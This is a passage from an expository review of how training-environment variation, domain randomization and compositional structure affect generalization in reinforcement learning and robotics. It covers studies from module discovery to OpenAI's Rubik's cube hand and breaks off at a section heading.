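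The condition on $C$ is the hardest for a designer of training environments to meet. Knowing how one shape covers another in a picture is easy, but it's much harder to know in advance how ice and a closing door will together affect the best route, and a designer who did know could probably have programmed the answer.

### Can a network discover the parts for itself?

Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*, asked when a network can find the parts from examples alone. In their setup, a "teacher" network has $M$ hidden modules, each a block of weights $\Theta^{(m)}$, and forms each task by adding some of them together:

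$$W=\sum_{m=1}^{M} z^{(m)}\,\Theta^{(m)}$$

Here $z^{(m)}$ is the amount of module $m$ in the task, and most of these amounts are zero. A "student" network receives the teacher's inputs and outputs, but not the modules or their amounts.

A student can train on every module and still fail on a new combination of them. Suppose there are six modules, and the training tasks combine only modules 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, or 5 and 6. The student can arrange its internal neurons in one order for modules 1 to 3 and in another for modules 4 to 6, because no training task requires the two orders to match. It may then fail on a task that combines 1 and 6. Adding tasks that combine 3 and 4 links the two groups and removes the problem. The paper uses the term "connected support" for training tasks that link all the modules in this way.

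The paper proves that, with connected support and a student of the same size as the teacher, a perfect fit in training carries over to every combination of modules. The number of training tasks needed grows only linearly with the number of modules. For modules linked in a chain of pairs, three tasks with different amounts of the two modules are enough for each pair, so ten modules, which form nine pairs, need $9\times3=27$ tasks. The proof assumes unlimited data for each task, so needing few tasks doesn't mean needing little data.

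Their experiments with limited data partly support this. Hypernetworks, which generate the weights of another network, handled unseen combinations when training covered all the modules, while two standard meta-learning methods did not. In another experiment, an agent collected coloured objects in a grid world, where up to three of eight hidden preferences determined each colour's value. Splitting the preferences into separate clusters during training increased errors on new combinations, even though the agent had seen a comparable number of combinations. Performance also fell when tasks combined more modules than any training task had. A generator that never changes more than two rules at once could therefore leave an agent unprepared for three simultaneous changes, even if every pair has appeared.

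Special architectures may be unnecessary at larger scale. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) trained ordinary fully connected networks on similar tasks. The input specified which modules each task used, either directly or through some code, instruction or set of examples. With 16 modules combined up to three at a time, the networks reached an $R^2$ of at least 0.95 on unseen combinations for all six ways of specifying the task. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks.

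Given enough data, bigger networks did better, even though they can memorize more. Memorizing every combination takes a network that grows exponentially with the number of modules, while the paper proves that a solution exists whose number of neurons grows only linearly. It does not prove that training will find that solution, but the experiments suggest that it often does.

The content of the training tasks still mattered a great deal. Networks generally failed on combinations that included a module absent from training, and did noticeably worse when a few modules had appeared only rarely. Making a few modules especially common did no harm. So a generator that switches on a rule in only one of every ten thousand environments does not adequately cover that rule. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) reached a similar conclusion for images in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*,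 finding that success on new combinations depended more on the diversity of the data than on the amount.

These experiments used synthetic tasks, for which the researchers knew the true modules. Redhardt and colleagues acknowledge that which training sets would suffice for real data is an open question, because the underlying process is mostly unknown. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) addresses the question for language models, giving conditions under which training can recover separate reasoning skills. A model can use these skills wherever their prerequisites hold, unlike whole reasoning templates, which stay tied to the context in which the model learned them.

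### A robot in three kitchens

Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, tested whether a physical robot arm could handle new combinations of properties it had encountered separately in training. The robot learned by imitating human demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning, but the designer faces the same problem of choosing which combinations to include. With $N$ properties and $k$ values for each, covering every combination takes on the order of $k^N$ changes to the scene, while covering every value once takes on the order of $kN$.

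The robot had to put a fork into a container. The researchers varied the fork's type and position, the container type, and the table's height and surface, with four values each, for a total of 1,024 possible scenes. They started from one base scene and changed one property at a time, which took 16 scenes and 160 demonstrations. Then they tested the robot on scenes that differed from the base in two properties at once. They also tested it in two new kitchens, in some cases with further changes to the fork, container or table height. Some policies also trained on BridgeData V2, an existing collection of robot data.

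| Training data | Success on unseen pairs | Success in new kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| One property varied at a time, plus existing data | 59 of 90 | 24 of 40 |
| One property varied at a time, no existing data | 28 of 90 | 11 of 40 |
| Base scene only, plus existing data | 22 of 90 | 1 of 40 |

A variant kept each change in place while making the next, so the scenes covered more varied combinations. It also used 160 demonstrations and did better still in the new kitchens, succeeding 31 times out of 40. In a simulation with five varied properties, it was the only economical method that clearly beat choosing combinations at random.

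These results suggest that training doesn't have to contain every combination. Sixteen of the 1,024 scenes were enough for the robot to succeed on about two-thirds of unseen pairs, at least with the help of the existing data. It generally did best on pairs that included a purely visual property, such as the table's surface. The worst pair was fork position and table height, with two successes in nine. Both change the grasp, so the robot had to make a movement that no demonstration had contained. These two properties interact, like the ice and the closing door, and Gao and colleagues suggest covering combinations of physical properties more thoroughly.

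The new kitchens also differed in ways the researchers had not deliberately varied, including lighting and the objects lying around. The existing data might have contributed to the robot's success there, and that success doesn't show that recombination alone can handle such differences.

### Similar environments can still be hard

One might hope that small differences between environments would be enough to make generalization easy. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, prove that they are not. They consider environments that share the same states and actions, and whose rewards and transition probabilities differ by at most a small amount. They also assume that some policy $\pi^*$ does nearly as well as possible in every one of them:

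$$V_M^{s}(\pi^*)\ \ge\ \max_{\pi'}V_M^{s}(\pi')-\alpha$$

Here $V_M^{s}(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $M$ starting from state $s$, and $\alpha$ is a small tolerance. The paper calls the condition Weak Proximity if the inequality holds only for the state in which episodes begin, and Strong Proximity if it holds for every state.

Under Weak Proximity, no algorithm can efficiently find a policy that generalizes in the worst case. "Efficiently" means that the number of queries to the environments grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of actions, the length of an episode and the number of dimensions that describe a state and action. The result holds even if each environment is easy to solve by itself and the learner can draw new environments freely and query any state without first reaching it.

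Under Strong Proximity, the paper gives an efficient algorithm for environments with deterministic transitions. The stronger condition matters once the agent leaves the good path, because Weak Proximity allows the best action in an off-path state to differ between environments. An action the agent learns there in one environment may therefore be wrong in another.

This is compatible with the results on modules because the assumptions differ. Malik and colleagues assume that environments are close together, while Schug and colleagues assume that tasks are built from a small set of shared parts. Only shared parts make a few tasks informative about all the others. The lower bound also concerns the worst case, and practical environments may be much easier. Still, a designer cannot conclude that a generator covers enough combinations of rules just because its environments are similar.

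### Many tasks from one family

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can learn a task from examples in its input without changing its weights. In regression, each task is a hidden function, and the model has to predict the function's output for a new input from examples of other inputs and their outputs. A family such as all straight lines contains infinitely many functions, so training can include almost none of them.

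*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) found that once the number of training tasks passed a threshold, a transformer could also solve unseen tasks from the same family. With too few training tasks, it behaved as if no others existed. A strictly Bayesian learner whose prior contained only the training tasks could never settle on a new one. The word "non-Bayesian" in the title refers to the model's departure from that ideal past the threshold, which is why it does better on new tasks.

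However, adding more tasks from one family does not extend training to other families. *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (2023) examined transformers trained on a mixture of function families. They were good at identifying a new function's family from examples when that family was in the mixture, but they failed on functions outside all of the families. The threshold therefore concerns how densely training samples a family the designer has already chosen.

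### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power failure in San Francisco showed that a familiar condition can cause trouble when it occurs in many places at once. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that 130,000 customers were without power at one point, and that videos showed several driverless Waymo taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

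Waymo's engineers had anticipated dark traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that Saturday. But a car would sometimes send a confirmation request before crossing. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time the requests spiked and formed a backlog. Some cars waited for a response on already congested streets, and the company eventually paused the service in the area.

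Scale made such a difference because requests can arrive faster than people can answer them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a support team can answer 20 requests a minute, each from a car facing one dark signal, as it might on any other day. At 15 requests a minute, nobody waits long, but at 30 the backlog grows by ten every minute, and after an hour 600 cars are waiting.

A list of on/off conditions would contain "traffic light dark" once, and a covering array would combine it with rain, night and roadworks. Neither would reveal the backlog, because it comes from many cars meeting dark signals at the same time. A generator that simulated one car at a time would also miss it, however many dark signals it produced. If the simulator had included the whole fleet and varied the number of dark signals, handling the outage would have meant extrapolating to more dark signals than training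 had covered. Without that variation, training could not include this kind of change.

This account comes from Waymo itself, and the confirmation checks were a deliberate safety procedure, so the episode is not evidence that a trained policy misread a traffic light. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted another effect of having so many robotaxis, which was that some were blocking others. It suggested that clearing them might require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every vehicle as independent. After the outage, Waymo began giving its cars information about regional power failures, so that a car at a dark signal could take the wider outage into account.

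## What happens when a rule changes outside what training varied?

Researchers can test the argument about unlisted changes by varying some properties while training an agent, then changing something else and measuring how far its performance falls. Few experiments do exactly this. Many instead push a varied property beyond its trained range or test agents trained without any variation. Readers need to know which of the four cases a test covers before they can interpret its results.

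### Physical parameters beyond the trained range

Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on six simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, driving a car up a hill and making a one-legged robot walk. Each task has three versions. The fixed version uses default values for two or three physical parameters. The random version draws each parameter from a range around its default at the start of each episode, and the extreme version draws it from two bands just outside that range. For HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot, the torso density is 1,000 in the fixed version, 750 to 1,250 in the random version, and either 500 to 750 or 1,250 to 1,500 in the extreme version.

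This test is harsh because every parameter of an extreme environment lies outside its random range. The researchers chose the ranges by hand so that an agent trained on the fixed version would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme one.

Each agent practised for 15,000 episodes and then faced 1,000 test episodes. An episode counted as a success if the agent reached a set goal, such as walking 20 metres. The interpolation score is the success rate of agents that met the random version in both training and testing. The paper's extrapolation score combines three success rates:

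$$\text{Extrapolation}=\sqrt[3]{S_{FR}\cdot S_{FE}\cdot S_{RE}}$$

F, R and E stand for the fixed, random and extreme versions. $S_{FR}$ is the success rate of agents trained on the fixed version and tested on the random one, and the other two terms follow the same pattern. Only $S_{RE}$ measures extrapolation as defined here, which means testing on values outside a range that training varied. The other two rates measure performance on unvaried axes, because those agents never saw these parameters change in training.

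The table gives average success rates over the six tasks, in percent:

| Algorithm | Fixed version only | Interpolation | Paper's extrapolation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| PPO | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85.4 | 85.2 | 59.3 |
| RL² with A2C | 45.8 | 46.3 | 33.5 |
| RL² with PPO | 22.2 | 29.9 | 21.4 |

A2C and PPO are standard learning algorithms. After a warm-up, EPOpt learns only from the 10% of episodes with the lowest returns, to focus on hard environments. RL² gives the network a memory that lasts for two episodes in the same environment, so it can infer the physics in the first and use it in the second.

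The standard algorithms did almost as well across the random range as in a fixed environment, and clearly worse outside it. The drop varied by task. On the one-legged robot, PPO scored 85.5% in the fixed version, 39.7% on interpolation and 10.4% on extrapolation. On the car task, however, A2C scored higher on extrapolation (89.7%) than on interpolation (84.1%). The researchers traced this to extreme settings outside the trained range, where a strong push made the task easier by carrying the car to the top in a few steps.

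The poor results for RL² are weak evidence about whether memory helps, because RL² with PPO had not learned the tasks in the first place. It succeeded in only 22% of episodes even when nothing varied. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concludes from later work that agents with memory that train over many versions of the physics can generalize well to unseen physics within a single task.

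Varied training also changed how the agents moved. Packer and colleagues describe HalfCheetah agents trained on the random and extreme versions that leaned forward and took short, stiff steps. These agents were slower but could recover after falling on their faces.

Newer experiments repeat the result when test conditions stay within the training range. *GzDRL* (2026) tested a quadrotor drone that balances an inverted pendulum. One policy trained with fixed parameters, and the other with mass, inertia and motor response times that varied by up to 10% either way. The 1,000 test episodes used the same variation, so the randomized policy only had to interpolate over a narrow range. It earned an average reward of 643, against 440 for the fixed policy. During training it had earned slightly less (398 against 428), as is usual with a harder training set.

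Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) made a more systematic comparison in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, using 18 control tasks and five breadths of training, from no variation to very wide ranges. One of their two tests used physics shifted away from the default. The shifted values lay outside the training range for the two narrowest settings, partly outside it for the middle one and inside it for the two widest. The same test therefore measured extrapolation for some agents and interpolation for others.

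In a comparison of PPO, SAC (which reuses old experience) and TD-MPC2 (which learns a model of the physics and plans with it), all three could benefit from domain randomization, and none had a consistent advantage. A learned model of the physics did not reliably make up for variation missing from training.

If developers know that friction might rise, they can widen its training range so that the new value falls inside it. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) says that the policy will be able to perform in the target environment if the randomization covers that environment's true parameters. But coverage does not guarantee success, since PPO's 39.7% on the one-legged robot came from inside the range. Developers also cannot widen the range of a property that the generator does not vary.

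### Varying one property and changing another

Packer and colleagues changed all the parameters together, so we cannot tell from their scores whether practice with one property helps with another. *CausalWorld* (Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues, 2020) lets researchers set many properties one at a time. In its simulator, a three-fingered robot moves blocks into a goal shape. The adjustable properties include gravity, floor friction, colours, and the mass, size and starting position of the blocks. Each property's values are split into two sets, A and B. Floor friction, for example, runs from 0.3 to 0.6 in set A and from 0.6 to 0.8 in set B.

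The researchers trained 180 agents, five for each combination of four tasks, three learning algorithms and three training regimes. Each of the five used a different random seed, which fixes the random choices in a training run, so comparing them shows how much the results depend on luck. In the first regime, nothing changed between episodes. In the second, each episode had a new goal position and orientation from set A. In the third, each episode drew all the properties from set A. The researchers then ran 12 tests, each of which varied some properties and left the rest at their defaults.

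In a block-pushing task, agents trained without variation did well in the default environment but poorly when the goal moved. Agents trained with many goals handled new goals robustly. Their results otherwise resembled those of agents trained without variation, so varying the goal apparently helped with little else.

One exception to this pattern was that agents trained with the block always starting in the same place could also push it from new starting places in set A. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the agents' exploration. During training, the agents shoved the block around the floor and then had to push it from wherever it ended up, so they practiced with many positions even though the generator never varied the starting one.

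Training can therefore include more variation than the designer's list of varied properties shows. This fits the earlier derivation, which also includes histories produced by the agent's own actions. But exploration can only vary what those actions can change, and pushing a block, for example, can't make it heavier.

The agents that trained with everything varied at once learned almost nothing. Their learning curves for pushing stayed flat, although PPO had 100 million time steps and the other two algorithms had 10 million. The paper suggests that the agents may have needed more practice, or that there may be no single strategy that works for every rule set when the agent cannot see which one applies.

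This failure does not always happen. Peng and colleagues' puck-pushing arm learned its task in about as many steps while many parameters varied. Part of the reason may be that their policy had a memory and the networks in CausalWorld did not, though the algorithms and parameter ranges also differed.

More recent work on larger models also found that varying several properties together can help. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) studied vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It tested variation in background, lighting, distracting objects on the table, table height and camera position. Varying any one of these alone improved success, both in unfamiliar simulated scenes and on a real robot. Table height and camera position helped most, and varying those two together with background or lighting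 worked better on most tasks than varying any single property. Changing the properties from frame to frame also worked better than the common practice of changing them once per episode.

### A change that should not matter

A scene's background colour doesn't affect which actions are right, so it isn't a rule, and an agent could cope with any colour by ignoring it. Slaoui, Clements and colleagues (2019) tested whether training teaches agents to do this in *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents balanced a pole on a cart and saw the scene only as an image.

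A "normal" agent trained on a white background. A "randomized" agent met backgrounds from half of all possible colours. A "regularized" agent acted only on white, but the researchers added a penalty to its training:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big\|f_\theta(s)-f_\theta(\phi(s))\big\|^2$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the network's weights, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$ is the quantity that the learning algorithm normally minimizes. The network turns an image $s$ into an internal description $f_\theta(s)$, and $\phi(s)$ is the same image with another background from the chosen half. The penalty is small when $f_\theta(s)$ and $f_\theta(\phi(s))$ are similar, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the penalty affects training.

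The researchers then tested the agents on greys from 1 (white) down to 0 (black). Training had included no grey at or below 0.5. Above 0.5, the regularized agent consistently outperformed the randomized one, but both did badly on the darker greys, which tested extrapolation. The normal agent had trained only on white, so every other colour was a change along an axis its training had not varied.

A result in the same paper shows why the penalty gives no protection outside the chosen colours. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be a policy's expected returns under two backgrounds, $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$. Then

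$$|\eta_1-\eta_2|\le\frac{2\,r_{\max}K_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\|\phi_1-\phi_2\|_\infty$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and the last term measures how far apart the two backgrounds make the images. The constant $K_\pi$ is the greatest change in the policy's action probabilities per unit of change in the image. A small $K_\pi$ guarantees that colour hardly affects the return. But the definition takes this maximum only over the backgrounds in the chosen set, so the guarantee stops at its edge.

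Widening the set of colours made training harder for the randomized agent. With an eighth of all colours, it learned more slowly than the other agents, and with half of them it also ended up with a worse score. In a car-racing game with the full range of colours, it failed to learn, while the regularized agent succeeded. Slaoui and colleagues still advise making the range as large as possible, because neither method worked outside it.

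### Hidden rules from a familiar family

*TAPE* (Pan, 2026) changes the rule that an environment follows, rather than physical parameters or colours, which vary by degrees. The environment is a row of 32 cells, and its rule is one of the 256 eight-entry tables that define cellular automata with a three-cell neighbourhood. At every step the agent flips one cell, and then the rule updates the whole row. The agent succeeds if it turns all the cells off within 32 steps. It sees the row and a clock but not the rule.

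Each training episode drew a rule from a training set, and 30 other rules remained for the test. Pan ran each method with 20 seeds. The table shows the share of successful episodes for a selection of them:

| Agent | Training rules | Held-out rules |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.070 | 0.042 |
| PPO with domain randomization | 0.069 | 0.040 |
| DQN with altered observations | 0.082 | 0.056 |
| DreamerV3-style agent | 0.062 | 0.036 |
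| Belief-tracking agent | 0.273 | 0.202 |

DQN, another standard algorithm, was trained here on rows with some cells shifted or flipped. The DreamerV3-style agent learns a model of the environment and trains inside it. Every learning agent, including plain PPO, was given a new rule in each episode, so the small difference between the two PPO results does not measure the effect of varying the rules.

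The belief-tracking agent works differently. It starts with a list of candidate rules, gives them equal probability and updates the probabilities after each step:

$$p_{t+1}(z)\propto p_t(z)\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[s_{t+1}=F_z(G(s_t,a_t))\big]$$

Here $z$ is a candidate rule, $G$ flips the cell the agent chose, and $F_z$ updates the row under rule $z$. The last factor is 1 if the candidate predicts the new row exactly and 0 otherwise, although in practice Pan uses a small positive number instead of 0. The agent then prefers actions that bring the row closer to the goal or reveal more about the rule.

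What this experiment tests depends on which rules are on the list. If the list contains all 256 rules, the agent can identify a held-out rule almost at once, because a single update of a 32-cell row can show all eight patterns. This works only because the designer put the held-out rule on the list. If the list contains only the training rules, the true rule is missing and the agent has to act on the closest candidate. Even a candidate with one wrong entry out of eight would mispredict about four of the 32 cells in a random row.

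Pan tried both lists but reports only one pair of scores, without saying which list produced it. The result shows that working out the rule is a better strategy than reacting by habit, but not that this works for an unlisted rule. The agent also knew in advance that some eight-entry table governed the row, whereas the learning agents had to discover this.

The conclusions are also limited because every learning agent in the table failed in more than 90% of episodes. The held-out rules seem especially hard, since 22 of the 30 produce chaotic patterns. Pan built a planner that knew the true rule and compared 512 random eight-step action sequences before every move. It succeeded in 18.7% of episodes. In a smaller check with one episode per held-out rule, a planner with the true rule solved two of the 30, and none of the chaotic ones. Part of the drop from training to held-out rules may therefore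 occur because the held-out rules are harder, rather than because they are unfamiliar.

Pan also reports the average distance between the final row and the goal, as a share of the 32 cells, to give more detail than the success rate alone. But in every result this distance equals one minus the success rate, so it adds no information. The distance reported for PPO with domain randomization, 0.931, also conflicts with another measure. The method ended 12.4% of its training-rule episodes within a distance of 0.1, so its average could be at most about 0.88.

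The held-out rules fill in the same eight entries as the training rules, so each is a new combination rather than a new kind of change. The experiment tested only one change outside what training varied, a longer time limit. When Pan doubled the limit to 64 steps, PPO with domain randomization fell from 0.040 to 0.034 on held-out rules. A policy that ignored the clock would have done at least as well as before, because an episode ends as soon as it succeeds. But the agents observe elapsed time as a fraction of the limit, so doubling the limit changed their observations at almost every step.

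### Keeping the changes secret

When the same people train an agent and choose its test, they can prepare it for the test without meaning to. This is why the SAIL-ON programme kept agent designers apart from novelty designers. For board games, it used a simulator called GNOME, which Kejriwal and Thomas (2025) describe in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*, with Monopoly as the main example.

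An agent plays a series of games against three opponents with fixed strategies. After a number of games that its developers do not know, the evaluators change something and keep the change until the series ends. The agent must signal when it has detected a change and react as it plays, without going offline to retrain. The evaluators compare its win rate before and after the change, and look separately at the last games, after it has had a chance to adapt.

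The evaluators had about 45 to 50 changes, in three categories. An attribute change alters a feature of something familiar, such as a rent. A class change adds a new kind of thing, such as a building that is neither a house nor a hotel. A representation change rearranges how the game presents things, for instance by scrambling the board. Small changes can matter a lot. If the game uses three dice instead of two, a player can't move the two spaces from Park Place to Boardwalk in one roll. If Boardwalk alone changes colour, its owner can build there without also owning Park Place, but if both change to the same new colour, nothing important is different.

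The changes were not completely secret. The developers knew the categories and had a public generator with examples, and the evaluators occasionally released some of the hidden changes so that teams could improve. The evaluation also relied on good faith, since an agent might detect a change from some quirk of the software. A more basic limit is that the evaluators had to think of every change themselves, so GNOME cannot test an agent on changes that nobody could have listed, though it can test changes that the agent's developers did not list.

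Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, report that their agent beat the other teams' agents on most measures in an independent evaluation of this kind. They decided against training a large neural network beforehand because they did not know which changes to expect. Instead, they wrote a formula that values a position by the agent's property, the rent it can expect to collect and pay, and its prospects of completing a colour group. The agent looks one move ahead and picks the move with the best value. When it notices that a rent or the behaviour of the dice has changed, it updates that quantity in the formula.

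The table shows the results for the changes that the evaluators rated as hard:

| Change | Games won | Games won by best competitor | Change correctly detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 63.6% | – |
| Attribute | 61.5% | 46.2% | 75% |
| Class | 28.9% | 43.2% | 48% |
| Representation | 81.6% | 67.7% | 32% |

Hard class changes wiped out nearly all of the agent's advantage, leaving its win rate close to the 25% expected among four equally good players. A plausible reason is that the agent's formula could represent a new rent but not a new kind of object. If so, the agent was limited to the kinds of change its designer had listed, just as a training generator is. This explanation is a guess, because the evaluators kept the details of the changes secret. Under hard representation changes the agent won more often than before, even though it correctly detected the change in only about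 a third of trials, so it did not have to recognize a change to cope with it.

These scores come from a hand-written planner, so they do not show how an agent trained over rule variants would have scored. Kejriwal and Thomas note that two of the three teams evaluated with GNOME did not use reinforcement learning.

### Fixed strategies under altered rules

Part of an agent's success after a rule change may come from having a strategy that happens to suit the new rules, rather than from learning or adapting. Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026), in *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds*, measured this with fixed strategies. They tested 30 for the repeated prisoner's dilemma under 20 changes to the payoffs, and 10 for poker under five changes to the rules, such as making players swap hands before they show their cards.

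In each round of the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. By default, both get 6 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other player gets nothing. Multiplying every payoff by 100 did not change the relative scores. In another version, a player who cooperated with a defector got 15,200 and the defector got only 1,110, so strategies that cooperated often scored much higher.

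To measure how disruptive a change is, the study compares the score of each strategy against every other before and after it:

$$\text{Impact}(N_j)=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq m}\big|A_j^{+}(i,m)-A^{-}(i,m)\big|$$

Here $N_j$ is the change and $n$ is the number of strategies. $A^{-}(i,m)$ and $A_j^{+}(i,m)$ are the scores of strategy $i$ against strategy $m$ before and after the change. In poker, the score is the strategy's share of the two players' money. Swapping hands had an impact of about 0.09, so the shares in a typical match moved by around nine percentage points. In the prisoner's dilemma, 27 of the 30 strategies had average scores that differed from their originals at the 99% confidence level.

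The study measures how much a rule change reorders the ranking of strategies, so that does not mean 27 strategies got worse. Because the two scores in any match add up to one, the average over all strategies is always 0.5. If one strategy's score falls, another's rises, and a change that made every strategy play equally badly would not show up in the scores.

Similar caution applies to its most surprising result, that a poker player who acted at random had the highest average robustness. Kejriwal and colleagues suggest that a strategy without a pattern has little for a rule change to disrupt. But their robustness score is the average share of the money a player holds after the changes, so a strategy that was already winning before them scores well. One of the more elaborate players held only 24% of the money against the random player before any rule changed, leaving the random player with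 76%.

A trained agent that wins after a secret rule change may have adapted, or its old habits may suit the new rules. The study suggests a control that would help to tell these apart, which is to run a frozen copy of the same agent through the change.

### How much of this evidence concerns an unvaried axis?

The table sorts the main tests by what each agent had practised:

| Test | What varied in training | Case |
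|---|---|---|
| Packer and colleagues, random to extreme | The same physical parameters | Extrapolation |
| Packer and colleagues, fixed to random or extreme | None of the tested parameters | Unvaried axis |
| Ahmed and colleagues, new goals after goal training | Goals | Interpolation |
| Ahmed and colleagues, other properties after goal training | Goals only | Unvaried axis |
| Slaoui and colleagues, darker greys after randomized training | Lighter colours | Extrapolation |
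| Pan, held-out rules | Other rules of the same form | New combination |
| Pan, longer time limit | Rules, but not the limit | Unvaried axis |

Some of the tests on unvaried axes do not address the critics' claim, because their agents trained in one fixed environment and so cannot show whether varying some properties prepares an agent for a change in a different one. Only two results bear on that directly, and neither is very encouraging. Ahmed and colleagues' goal-trained agents did about as well on other properties as agents that had seen no variation, and Pan's longer time limit slightly reduced success. Both are small pieces of evidence from simulations, in which the agents either saw few properties vary during training or rarely succeeded.

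Some results suggest that training can help with changes it did not include. *AgentRobustBench* found that a language model trained with other disturbances, but no runtime errors, recovered about 27% of the performance that an ordinarily trained version lost to such errors. Some robots have also coped with physical changes that their simulators could not produce.

The secret changes in SAIL-ON are a stronger test, but the agent with detailed results had not trained over rule variants. None of these experiments tested the critics' claim directly. A direct test would train one agent over many varied properties and another without variation, then have evaluators test both on secret changes.

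## Why do some randomized robots cope with changes nobody simulated?

Physical robots provide the most encouraging evidence for training over rule variants. Several robots trained only in simulation have kept working in mud, with a locked knee or with a glove over the hand, though none of these conditions appeared in training. This may be partly because a change missing from training often affects a robot's movements in much the same way as one that was included. A policy with memory can then adjust to the effect without identifying the cause.

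### A robot hand and a Rubik's cube

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) trained a five-fingered robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube. Ordinary software worked out which moves would solve the puzzle, and the policy, a neural network with memory, had to carry them out by turning the top face or flipping the cube to bring another face to the top. The policy trained only in simulation, for the equivalent of about 13,000 years.

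In earlier work, the team had chosen the range of each property by hand, which took months of tuning. They now used automatic domain randomization, which works as follows:

1. Start with a single environment based on measurements of the real hand, so each property's range contains only one value.
2. In about half of the episodes, draw every property at random from its current range and train the policy.
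3. In the other half, fix one property at the top or bottom edge of its range, draw the rest at random, and count how many moves the policy completes.
4. After 240 such episodes at one edge, take the average. If it is at least 20 moves, push the edge outward by a small step. If it is 10 or fewer, pull the edge back in.

The procedure sets how far each property varies, but people chose which properties the simulator could vary, including friction, gravity, the size and mass of the cube, the stiffness and range of the joints, and delays in the hand's response.

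Akkaya and colleagues acknowledge that they could not randomize an effect that the simulator did not model. To help cover such effects, they added disturbances from neural networks with random weights. Each episode used a new network, which altered the hand's commands and pushed on the pieces of the cube based on the positions of the fingers and cube. In simulation, these random networks prepared the policy better than networks trained to be as disruptive as possible.

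To measure the effect of wider ranges, the researchers used an easier task, in which the hand turned a plain block to one orientation after another, up to 50 in a row. They defined the breadth of training as the average logarithm of the range widths:

$$\text{Breadth}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\big(\phi_i^{H}-\phi_i^{L}\big)$$

Here $d$ is the number of properties, and $\phi_i^{L}$ and $\phi_i^{H}$ are the edges of the range for property $i$. The table shows the average number of successful turns:

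| Training | Breadth | In simulation | On the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand, 14 days | At most −0.35 | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, after 4 days | −0.14 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, after 14 days | 0.13 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, longest run | 0.39 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The fairest comparison is between the two policies trained for 14 days, because they differed only in their randomization ranges. They did about equally well in simulation, but the one whose ranges were set automatically did five times as well on the real hand. Each real-world figure comes from ten trials.

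Hand-set ranges had worked better before the team modified the hand and its surroundings. An earlier policy averaged 18.8 turns on the robot its designers had tuned it for, but only 4.0 after the modifications. A more accurate simulator also helped. On a simplified cube, modelling how the finger joints pull on each other and calibrating the simulated hand raised the average from 4.8 face turns to 14.3.

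The test for the full Rubik's cube was a sequence of 43 moves. The hand started with a solved cube and scrambled it, which is as hard for the hand as solving it. In ten trials, the best policy completed the sequence twice and got at least halfway six times. It relied on sensors inside the cube to track the faces. With cameras alone, it got halfway twice and never finished.

### A glove, tied fingers and an erased memory

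The researchers then put a rubber glove on the real hand, tied fingers together, covered the hand and cube with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. The policy still managed several turns and flips under each condition. However, they did not measure success rates, so we cannot tell how much the glove or the tied fingers reduced performance. They also did not report the same tests on a policy trained on narrower ranges, which would have shown whether the wide ranges were responsible for the policy's robustness.

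The researchers measured the effect of other changes in 10,000 simulated runs of up to 50 flips. After the 10th and 30th flips, they either erased the policy's memory, redrew all the randomized properties, or froze a random joint.

Without interference, the policy sped up from about 5.6 seconds for the first flip to about 4 seconds for later ones. Erasing its memory made the next flip much slower, but it then recovered. Since neither the hand nor the cube had changed, the slowdown must have come from the lost information. Randomly choosing new physics settings also slowed the policy down and caused more failures, probably because it was still acting on what it had learned about the old ones.

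When a joint froze, failures jumped and then gradually declined, but the policy never did as well as in runs where the joint had been frozen from the start. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that its memory may have settled too firmly on the earlier conditions, or that it needed more time. The redrawn physics values stayed within the ranges used in training, so only the frozen joint resembled a change that training had left out, and even there, training had varied how far the joints could move.

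### Walking through mud and snow

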